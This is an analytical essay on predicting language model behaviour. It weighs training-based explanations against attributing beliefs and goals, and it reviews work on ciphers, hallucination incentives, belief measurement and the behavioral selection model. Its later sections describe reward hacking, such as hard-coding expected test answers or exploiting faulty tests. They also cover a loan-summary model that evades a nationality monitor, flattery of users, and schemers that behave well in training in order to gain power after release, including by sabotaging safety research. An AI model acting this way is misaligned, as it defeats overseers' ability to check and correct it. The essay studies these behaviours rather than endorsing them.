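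The goal still helps us predict some things, such as that GPT-4 will reply with an attempt at the hidden message rather than a history of ciphers. The training record is a better guide to which attempts will fail, and it is easy to use because anyone can count how often a cipher appears in public web text before running a test.

### Tests on reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. o1 was a harder test for the approach, because its training rewarded solving the kind of problem on which GPT-4 had failed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their experiments on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

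o1 did much better, especially on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, where GPT-4 had managed 3%. But it still did better with likely answers on all four of the tasks that tested this. In decoding ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the likeliest sentences to 47% for the least likely.

On the original tasks, o1 scored about equally well on the common and rare versions. Scores close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded messages were less likely sentences, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It also generated far more hidden reasoning on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs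 of tasks, the amount of reasoning hardly differed.

McCoy and colleagues take both the gains and the remaining gaps as support for their approach, attributing the gains to reasoning training and the gaps to next-word prediction. But if successes can be attributed to one stage of training and failures to another, the account could fit almost any result after the fact. The better evidence is that the gaps ran in the direction they had published a year earlier, even though this model was trained differently.

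Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest newer test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in several programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages. GitHub lists between 340 and 60,000 times fewer projects for these languages than for Python. The results fit the prediction about rare tasks, but the languages' inventors also made them hard to use on purpose. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. The highest score in an obscure language was in Befunge-98, which has 86 listed projects, even though Brainfuck has 2,028.

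Counting gives weaker support. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 counted more accurately when the answer was a common number, such as 30, than when it was a less common one, such as 29. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 newer models to count identical items in a row. Each model was reliable up to some length, typically about 50 items, and then failed abruptly. Turning on reasoning did not change the typical limit. When the models made larger errors, they often answered with round numbers. Round numbers are common in text, so McCoy and colleagues would expect these errors, but a person who had lost count might also guess a round number.

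In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) showed random letters to three small models that do not use extended reasoning and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No shift was a better answer than any other, but every model chose some shifts more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. A general fact about Internet text therefore cannot fully explain the favourites, and predicting a particular model's would require more detail about its training.

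### Why language models guess

OpenAI researchers have explained hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact, in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. They show that a model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them by checking whether it gives each one more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also produce errors when it writes:

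error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

A model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday it has not learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of such patternless facts a pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result depends on calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match how often things are true or occur. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

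The rest of the explanation concerns how developers score models after pretraining. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so even a 1% chance is better than admitting ignorance. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The average score for a guess becomes

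p − 3(1 − p)

A guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6. Saying "I don't know" is better because it still scores zero. Guessing is the better choice only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above t.

Benchmarks need not be part of training, and OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that they do not directly cause hallucinations. Their influence is indirect, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, because developers use the scores to choose their data, methods and models. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three-quarters of the questions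 wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer. A company that chose between them by accuracy alone would keep o4-mini, the model that guesses.

Unlike this explanation, the claim that the model wants to deceive its users gives no reason for errors to cluster on facts that are rare in the training data. A deceiver could just as well lie about Einstein's birthday, which models seldom get wrong. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the model wants to deceive, its developers need to find and remove the motive, but if scoring has favoured guessing, they can start by penalising wrong answers.

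In an experiment in the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models declined to answer more often when the rule penalized errors more heavily, which is evidence against a fixed wish to mislead. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still guessed so much that they would have scored higher by never answering. One would expect this overconfidence if developers had long rewarded guessing, but a model that was bad at judging its own knowledge would show it too.

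However, deception is a weak alternative explanation. A stronger one is that the model wants a high score, which, like the incentive account, predicts that it will guess less when errors are penalized more heavily. The incentive account does not depend on whether training gives models such a motive.

The account also doesn't easily explain invented references, such as the article about naps and spelling. Publications tend to appear in many places, including journals, personal web pages and other papers' reference lists, so models should know them well if the argument about facts that appear only once is right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references have nevertheless been a prominent source of hallucinations, and suggest that a neural network may just store titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it moves the explanation from the training data to the architecture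 after the prediction has failed.

### Which stage of training to cite

McCoy and colleagues (2023) analysed only next-word prediction and left instruction tuning for later work. They reasoned that pretraining takes up much more of a model's training and so probably does more to shape its basic nature. But a short stage can have large effects. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala had already noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that post-training tends to reduce hallucinations but worsen calibration, so someone who considered only pretraining would get both hallucination and calibration wrong.

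After testing o1, McCoy and colleagues concluded that a complete analysis must include every kind of optimization a system has been through. This is surely right, but it makes prediction harder, because different kinds of optimization can favour different answers, and listing them does not show which one will determine the output. If a model is asked for an obscure person's birthday, pretraining favours a plausible date. Raters who reward honesty would favour "I don't know", while a benchmark that counts only right answers would favour a date, as pretraining does.

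The approach is safer if you write down what each training stage favours in the new situation before looking at the result. Where the stages agree, the prediction is firm. For o1, next-word prediction and reasoning training both favoured the correct decoding when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and accuracy was 92%. When the message was unlikely, next-word prediction favoured something else, and accuracy fell as low as 47%. The analysis gave the direction of this drop, but nobody could have worked out from a description of o1's training whether to expect 47% or 80%.

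Developers can often find out which training stage is responsible by testing the same model before and after each one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's calibration. Outsiders usually have less information. McCoy and colleagues used public collections of web text as stand-ins for OpenAI's data, and they could only infer that o1 had probably been trained substantially on next-word prediction, since OpenAI did not say so.

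### When developers have trained the failures away

Many of the failures that made this approach persuasive are disappearing. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues reported that several models could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports letter-counting tests of six models, which together answered correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

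If a model gets everything right, it has no errors for us to predict from its training history. McCoy and colleagues have a partial answer, because they claimed only that some tasks would be harder for models than others, not that models could not do them. Greater difficulty can show up in other ways, as when o1 needed more reasoning for the rare acronyms, or when the gap in sorting returned with harder lists.

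But if researchers may keep making a test harder until a gap appears, no result can count against their explanation. They need to say in advance which measure should show the gap, and to make the common and rare versions harder in the same way. If there is still no gap, pretraining may have shaped the model's ability, but citing it no longer helps anyone predict performance on that task. This may already be true of o1 on Pig Latin and the temperature formula, where it did about as well on the rare version as on the common one and used about the same amount of reasoning. McCoy and colleagues did not try harder versions of those two tasks.

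They suggested that giving the system a component that involves no probabilities, such as one that runs Python code, might remedy the remaining gaps. A chatbot that decoded messages by running a correct three-line program should do as well with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3. This prediction is still a design-level explanation, but it relies on how the company built the product. A customer deciding whether to trust the chatbot with an unusual cipher would learn more from finding out whether it runs code than from knowing that it began as a predictor of Internet text.

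## The case for attributing beliefs and goals

Knowing how common a cipher is on the web helps us predict whether a language model will decode it, but most users need other kinds of prediction. Suppose a programmer's project uses a tool called Poetry, and Google's Gemini keeps suggesting commands for a different tool, virtualenv. The programmer decides that Gemini thinks the project uses virtualenv, and corrects this in the next prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a similar case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* to show that people attribute beliefs to language models effortlessly and often get useful predictions by doing so. The attributed belief explains the wrong commands and suggests how to stop them, whereas a description of Gemini's training would have been little help.

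### When a pattern in behaviour is real

Interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs and goals if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. Its best-known defenders are Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's conclusion in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

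Dennett argued for attributing beliefs and goals by imagining Martians who know all of physics and can predict people particle by particle. A Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, and cannot see how the human managed without one.

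When a stockbroker orders shares, the Martian can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but its method doesn't reveal that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Someone who knows what the broker wants can make one prediction that covers all of these movements, including ones that have never happened before.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a general test. A pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. For example, listing every dot in a grid of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes with nine stray dots, a description can give the stripes and the positions of the strays. Each position takes 10 bits, so the exceptions take only 90, and the description is much shorter than the list. The stripes are a real pattern, though imperfect. Flipping half of the dots at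 random would destroy it.

On this account, beliefs and goals are like the stripes in that they give a short description of what someone does, with some errors. Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. One could build a chess-playing computer out of patterns of these cells. Applying the rule to every cell would predict the computer's next move with certainty but take immense work, whereas assuming that it wants to win might give the right move in seconds.

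However, these examples compare beliefs and goals with a complete physical description, and almost any summary would be simpler than that. They do not show that beliefs and goals predict better than a design-level explanation, which is also a summary. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) also omits this comparison. It argues that in cases where a language model makes up a name for something new, beliefs, desires and intentions explain this more easily than the details of the model's implementation do. That may well be true, but an explanation based on the model's training does not need those details either.

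### What ChatGPT wants

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) applied interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* On their definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They call their view objective interpretationism because they think these beliefs and desires are real and not just a manner of speaking. Goldstein has compared beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if they are part of the best theory of the geological data. On this view, beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, even if nothing inside the system is structured like a belief.

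This comparison requires the best theory to do better than its rivals, not just better than a list of details. If an account of ChatGPT's training explained everything that its supposed desires explain, and more, the best theory might not include those desires.

Finding out what ChatGPT wants also means finding out what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines wanting and believing in terms of each other. Someone wants a thing if they are inclined to act in ways that would achieve it if their beliefs were true. Someone believes a thing if they are inclined to act in ways that would get them what they want if that belief were true. If ChatGPT tells a student that an essay is excellent, it might want to be honest and believe the essay is excellent, or want to please the student and believe the essay is poor.

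An interpretationist would look for situations in which these two hypotheses predict different behavior. For example, the student could resubmit the essay in a new conversation and say that a rival wrote it. An honest model should give the same verdict, while a model that wants to please should find more faults. If one hypothesis predicts correctly over many such tests, the interpretationist concludes that it describes what ChatGPT wants.

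The best cases for this approach are systems that do more than talk. *AI Wellbeing* discusses an AI agent that plans a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a task into smaller ones, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Anyone who knows what the user asked for and what the agent has found out so far can often predict its next step. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether such agents have beliefs and desires, partly because users set the agents' goals and because several stages of training and prompting shape their behaviour without any clear order of priority.

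### The missing blueprint

The design stance works for most computer programs, but Angelou (2024) argues in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* that it has little to offer for language models. Programmers can understand ordinary software by what they designed it to do, but the developers of a language model only set up a training process, and the model's way of doing the task came out of that training. One can still describe the model as a trained system, or as layers of a neural network, but Angelou thinks this makes hardly any difference to someone trying to get useful answers from it.

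One reply is that the training process can take the place of the designer. Biologists explain eyes by what natural selection favoured, though nobody designed them. McCoy and colleagues explained GPT-4 by what its training favoured, without a design to work from, and their predictions about ciphers were good. The cipher results also count against Angelou's claim that the outputs of the best models are in practice indistinguishable from a person's. A reader of the essay objected that hallucinations are gaps in understanding where the intentional stance fails.

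The argument is more convincing when applied to particular conversations. A given model has the same training in every conversation, so a description of that training cannot by itself explain why the model behaves differently in two of them. The explanation must also connect the prompt to the reply. For ciphers, McCoy and colleagues could do this using the frequency of words and tasks in web text, but most requests have no such frequency to look up.

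Suppose a user writes that the airline has cancelled their flight to Oslo and that the wedding is tomorrow at noon. If the model wants to help and believes the user, it will probably suggest other flights and trains that arrive before noon, and leave the refund for later. Someone who starts from training would predict the sort of reply raters liked. To work out which reply that is, they would have to ask what would help a person who needs to be in Oslo by noon, which is the same reasoning the goal-based explanation uses.

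Defenders of design-level explanation can fairly answer that this reasoning is about the user's goals and the raters' tastes, and attributes nothing to the model. But in cases like this one, the two explanations give the same prediction, and the goal-based one is faster to use. Their predictions differ mainly where the raters liked something that does not help the user, such as flattery. In those cases, the training record contains information that the simple goal of helping leaves out.

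Angelou also relies on training to say what a language model's goals are, and suggests that in a broad sense the model's goal is to model text, much as the goal of humans is reproduction. Smith and colleagues point out that reducing the training loss is too abstract to be much use as a psychological goal, and the same is true of modeling text. Saying that a dog's goal is to spread its genes would be just as little help in predicting what it will do next.

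### Sixteen answers from one number

How well do attributed beliefs actually predict what a model does? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each case they used turned on a yes-or-no fact that the model did not know, and there were 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model read a short profile of a person from a US health survey. The unknown fact was whether the person had chronic kidney disease.
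- **Werewolf.** In this game, most players try to work out who has the hidden role of werewolf, while the werewolves try to eliminate them. The model read the transcript of a game from one player's point of view. The unknown fact was whether a certain other player was a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model read the materials for an experiment with two conditions. The unknown fact was whether the average outcome would be higher in the first condition.

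Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 outputs on every case. Three were estimates of how likely the fact was, given as a number, as a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and as one of five ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came with no criterion. The other 12 used four probability thresholds, and presented each threshold in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, the model had to decide whether to

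- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%,
- accept a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise, or
- screen the patient if missing a case was four times as costly as an unnecessary screening.

These amount to the same decision. Someone who thinks the probability of disease is p expects to win 4p − (1 − p) points from the bet, which is positive only when p is above 20%.

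If a model acts as if it has a belief about the patient, a single number should account for all 16 outputs. Smolin and Wilder called this number z. It lies between 0 and 1, and they interpreted it as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. They assumed that the probability the model states varies around z, and that its decisions follow this formula:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

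The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each type of decision has its own α and β, which together determine the threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. How sharply the model's choices change around the threshold depends only on β. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and β is 2, a model with a degree of belief of 0.3 will choose to screen about 75% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.1 will do so about 16% of the time.

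The formula is deliberately rigid, because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough. It requires β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. It also treats the outputs as independent once z is known, so z has to capture everything they have in common. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number and, separately, allowing more flexible curves, but neither change detectably improved the predictions.

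They estimated α and β from some of the cases and tested the formula on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood estimates and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates. They scored the predictions by concordance and R-squared. For screening, for example, concordance is how often the formula gave a higher chance of being screened to a patient the model chose to screen than to one it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. R-squared measures how much smaller the squared errors are than those from always predicting the average answer. It is 0% for predictions no better than the average and 100% for perfect ones.

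For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R-squared was between 60% and 90%. Both were much lower for less capable models. These models were still more likely to answer yes when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold of z.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether what they had learned from some kinds of decision would carry over to new kinds. They used one formula for all three ways of presenting a threshold:

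logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold in the instructions, and α and β are the same for every presentation. The researchers fitted the formula to two presentations, or two domains, and used it to predict decisions in the remaining one. In the hardest version both were new, so the formula might have to predict bets on kidney disease without having been fitted to any bets or any patients. They still inferred z from the model's other answers about the same case. For the most capable models, the ranking score stayed close to 1 and R-squared was roughly 60% to 80%. The less capable models became significantly harder to predict.

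One reason to attribute beliefs and goals to stronger models is that wording affected their decisions less. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. The strongest models showed little of this effect and stayed closest to the thresholds in their instructions.

For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all 15 other answers, which makes the method more practical for everyday use. Someone who wants to predict what such a model will decide about a patient can ask it for the probability that the patient has the disease.

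### What the sixteen answers leave open

This is good evidence that attributed beliefs can predict a capable model's answers to well-defined questions. It is much weaker evidence about goals, especially lasting ones, which need to be measured separately. For most of the decisions, the instructions gave the model an aim by specifying a threshold, a payoff or a cost. The experiment shows that capable models act on such instructions in a way that fits their stated beliefs, but it doesn't show what they would pursue without being given an aim.

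Smolin and Wilder also did not compare their predictions with predictions based on training history. R-squared measures only how much better their predictions are than always guessing the average. A simple program that computed a patient's risk score and applied the stated threshold would pass their test almost perfectly. An interpretationist could accept that this program has a very simple belief, but most people would explain the program by its design.

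Predictions based on a model's training would probably do well on some parts of the experiment. Developers train models to follow instructions, so one would expect better-trained models to apply the stated thresholds more accurately. But nobody could tell from this whether a model would recommend screening a particular 70-year-old man who is physically active and has no history of diabetes. Predicting that requires an answer from the model about the same man, or much more information about how it weighs each fact. However, one cannot tell from the inferred belief, z, how the model came to hold it. If the model underestimates the risk for some group of patients, z will predict its decisions about them, but the model's training data may be a better guide to which other patients it will misjudge.

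### Shanahan's caution about mental words

Some critics accept that words like "believes" can be useful for prediction but worry that they mislead people. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, saw no harm in saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody takes this literally. But language models are so good at human conversation that people may forget such words are a shorthand.

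Shanahan compared a man named Bob with a simple chatbot that gives the same answer as Bob, that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob understands that another person asked the question and will hear his answer, and he can check it by consulting Wikipedia or arguing with a friend. The chatbot produces a likely continuation of text and can do none of this. Shanahan therefore thought it did not really know where Burundi is, although someone might casually say it did. He did not rule out that a system built on a language model could have beliefs.

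In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these systems. A quasi-belief is whatever interpretationism would call a belief, leaving open whether it is a genuine one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and defends attributing beliefs and desires themselves, while recommending more caution about consciousness. Either approach is enough for predicting behaviour. Many systems have also become less like Shanahan's chatbot. For example, a coding agent that runs a test and rewrites its code when the test fails is checking its work against something other than human-written text.

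Some of the caution about attributing beliefs to AI still matters for prediction. When we say that a person believes something, we expect many other things of them, and these expectations may not hold for a language model. Most people who could decode a cipher with a shift of 3 could also decode one with a shift of 2, but GPT-4 usually could not. Smolin and Wilder likewise warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. It is safer to test each of these expectations than to assume they all hold because we say a model "believes" something.

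### Instability between conversations

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models may be that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. This makes it hard to see the model as using many means to reach one goal.

One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A model that plays chess with you today may want to win, even though it only wanted to write poetry yesterday. Goldstein and Lederman also treat conversations as the agents, while others attribute the goals to a persona that the model portrays. Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing between conversations. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the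 variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. But evidence from one line of reasoning usually helped to predict decisions made after another, so the beliefs were not completely separate.

If every conversation has its own agent, goal-based explanation is less useful for predicting behavior in new situations, because what we learn about one agent's desires may not apply to the next. We would need another reason to expect the two to be alike, and the obvious one is that they had the same training.

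The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. On this view, the model tells different people different things because that pleases them, and it doesn't believe some of what it says. This hypothesis is bolder and could predict a lot. But if its defenders can explain any inconsistent answer as a lie meant to please someone, no answer could count against it. They therefore have to say beforehand what would please each user.

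### When neither the goals nor the beliefs are known

If we know two of three things about someone (what they want, what they believe and what they do), we can often work out the third. Smith and colleagues call this the intentional triad. This inference works quite well for animals because we have a good idea of what they want, which in most situations is to feed, flee, fight or mate. When a dog heads for unattended food, for example, we can infer what it believes about the food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour, so the attribution is, in Smith and colleagues' words, "very underdetermined".

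The test with the student's essay shows the difficulty. Telling the model that a rival wrote the essay was supposed to change only what would please the student. But the model might take the mention of a rival as evidence that the essay is weak, or as a request to play a harsh critic. Smith and colleagues note that changes in context easily alter what models seem to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. In an ordinary chat, there are also no actions to compare with the model's words. If it praises the essay in one conversation and criticizes it in another, it is not clear which verdict reflects what it believes.

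They give a more worrying example from an experiment on loan applications. A model summarized each application, and another copy of it used the summary to decide on the application. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have believed that the monitor was watching and wanted to hide its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing critically about certain people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could establish which explanation is right.

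One can investigate such cases by changing what the system has reason to believe. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. With the loan model, one could make clear that the monitor is gone. A model that had been hiding its reasons might then begin to mention nationality, while one that was writing out of habit should continue as before.

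Some underdetermination is harmless. If a colleague has left a keycard at home, it may be impossible to say whether they believe it is on the bed or just somewhere in the bedroom. Smith and colleagues use this example to show that even human beliefs have no perfectly exact content. It makes little difference which belief we attribute, as long as both predict that the colleague will go home to look. But the two accounts of the loan model predict different behaviour once the monitor is gone, so the choice between them matters.

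Another solution is to hold one part of the triad fixed. Smolin and Wilder could infer beliefs from decisions because most of their instructions specified the goal. Beliefs are also easier to infer when an agent acts in the world. If an agent says a file is worthless but keeps a backup of it, the backup is some evidence of what the agent believes. But neither method reveals what a model wants when nobody has given it a goal. With animals, we can start from the drives that natural selection would have favoured. The closest equivalent for a language model is what its training rewarded, so explaining its behaviour by its goals may first require explaining it by its training.

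## Views that derive an AI's motives from its training

Two recent theories are attempts to infer a language model's goals from its training, much as we infer an animal's goals from natural selection. In the first, the model's likely motives are those that would have earned the most reward. In the second, they are those of the sort of character who would have written the responses that developers trained the model on. Both theories use training history to identify goals rather than to explain behavior without them, and under both, a model trained with rewards need not want reward.

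### Why rewarding a model need not make it want reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued against this inference in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the training algorithm strengthen the computations that led to the action. These computations are about where the rubbish is and how to grip it, so the robot acquires a rule such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". The algorithm would strengthen a computation about the button only if one had contributed to the action.

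Training selects for high reward, but it may not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, for example, rewarding the agent for reaching the coin also favoured running to the end of the level, where the coin was.

Turner defines an agent as optimizing for reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Much of what people call reward hacking does not show that a model does this. For example, a model may copy the expected answers into its program so that the program passes its tests without solving the problem. The model may have learned only that this is a way to finish such tasks.

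The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of this dispute is about which algorithms to consider. Turner's essay was about methods that make rewarded actions more likely, and Turner accepts that an agent programmed to search for the highest reward would pursue it.

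Language models raise a harder problem for the argument because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward. Turner had assumed that agents would not think about reward early in training, so training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. Turner has since conceded the problem and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it by itself. The argument therefore does not settle whether a particular model wants reward, or what else it might want.

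### How the behavioral selection model works

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare the candidate motives. Mallen and Shlegeris expect an AI to end up with motives that cause behaviour that leads training to strengthen those motives.

Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that affects what it does, such as the rule about grabbing rubbish. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. One way to measure this is to disable the pattern and compare the probabilities of the AI's actions:

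influence = KL(probabilities without the pattern ‖ probabilities with it)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. Suppose an AI copies the expected answer in 50% of its attempts, but in only 10% when researchers disable a certain pattern. The pattern's influence in that situation is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37.

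Mallen and Shlegeris define a motive as a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a particular outcome, which can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. They mean this only as a description of behaviour, and they point out that it could fit any behaviour, since one can always attribute a separate motive for each action. The same problem arises with Dennett's lectern. The view's predictions therefore have to come from claims about which motives training favours.

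To test a candidate motive, one works out what an AI with that motive would do in training, then traces the effects of those actions through a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges responses. Arrows run from the agent's code to the passed tests and the score, from those to the reward, and from the reward to the motive's influence after the AI's release. The more an AI's actions increase the influence of the motive behind them, the "fitter" that motive is.

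The last step is to account for the prior, which covers everything else that makes some motives more likely than others, including what the AI learned in pretraining. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this loosely to Bayesian inference. A motive can be very fit and still unlikely if the AI initially had little tendency towards it.

A motive's fitness can also depend on what the AI is able to do. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will, and training will not strengthen the motive, because the edit does not affect the reward that training uses. If it cannot edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which also raises the real reward, so training strengthens the motive.

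### A hundred tests, ten of them faulty

Suppose a coding agent's reward is the share of 100 tests its program passes, but 10 of the tests are faulty and accept only a wrong answer. An agent that wants to write correct code passes 90 tests, while one that wants to pass tests gives the faulty ones the wrong answers they accept and passes all 100.

As a simplification, suppose that each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by the reward it earns. After n rounds,

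influence of correctness / influence of passing tests = starting ratio × 0.9ⁿ

If the two motives start out equal, the motive to pass tests is about ten times as influential after 22 rounds. If pretraining made the motive to write correct code 1,000 times as influential at the start, the motive to pass tests takes about 66 rounds to catch up. A small difference in reward can therefore overcome a strong prior if training lasts long enough.

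But this calculation assumes that the agent discovers which wrong answers the faulty tests accept. If it never does, both motives lead to the same programs and earn 90, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding such an answer in each attempt and makes 10,000 attempts. It then has a 99% chance of never finding one, in which case the faulty tests have no effect on its motives.

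Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because the models never tried them. An early penalty can have the same result. If developers catch an agent using a crude trick a few times, it may never try the subtler version that they would have missed. Someone who knows only the scoring rule may therefore predict too much cheating. To predict more accurately, they need to know what the agent tried, which developers can look up in their training records but customers usually cannot.

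Even when training rewards wrong answers, it might change the agent's beliefs rather than its motives. The agent might still want to do what its developers want but come to believe that they want the answers the faulty tests accept. Developers could investigate by convincing the agent that they don't want those answers. An agent that was only mistaken should then stop giving them, while one that wants to pass tests should continue.

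### Motives that earn full marks

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that would earn the maximum reward in their simplified example but could lead to very different behaviour after training.

Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely connected to it, such as continued influence over what the AI does. Developers could distinguish these two aims by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. An agent that wants reward would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train this tendency away, while an agent that wants lasting influence would refuse. After release, fitness-seekers will probably keep doing whatever the current scoring rules favour, which Mallen and Shlegeris think makes them easier to control than schemers.

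Schemers have a goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, that they can achieve only by keeping their influence after training. They behave well in training for the sake of that goal. After release, they will probably try to gain lasting power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Scheming can lower an agent's reward, for example if the agent deliberately does poor safety research or mistakes a trap for a real chance to seize power.

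An AI could also have a mixture of narrow motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and flattering the user when a reward model is judging the reply. Its behaviour after release depends on the mixture and may be similar to its behaviour in training. Such an AI may have no suitable motive for a new kind of task. If it still knows what would score well, further training should push it towards a more general motive. But if developers use only a few scoring methods, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

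Because all of these motives earn the same reward, the prediction depends on how likely we think each one is before considering reward, and the arguments about that conflict. Some people think schemers are more likely because there are many more long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. But wanting reward directly takes less reasoning than wanting it for the sake of a distant goal, and narrow habits may take even less. One reader objected that we can't conclude anything from counting possible goals unless we know which ones a neural network readily learns. Without that knowledge, the theory is better for predicting what an AI with a given motive would do than for finding out which motive it has.

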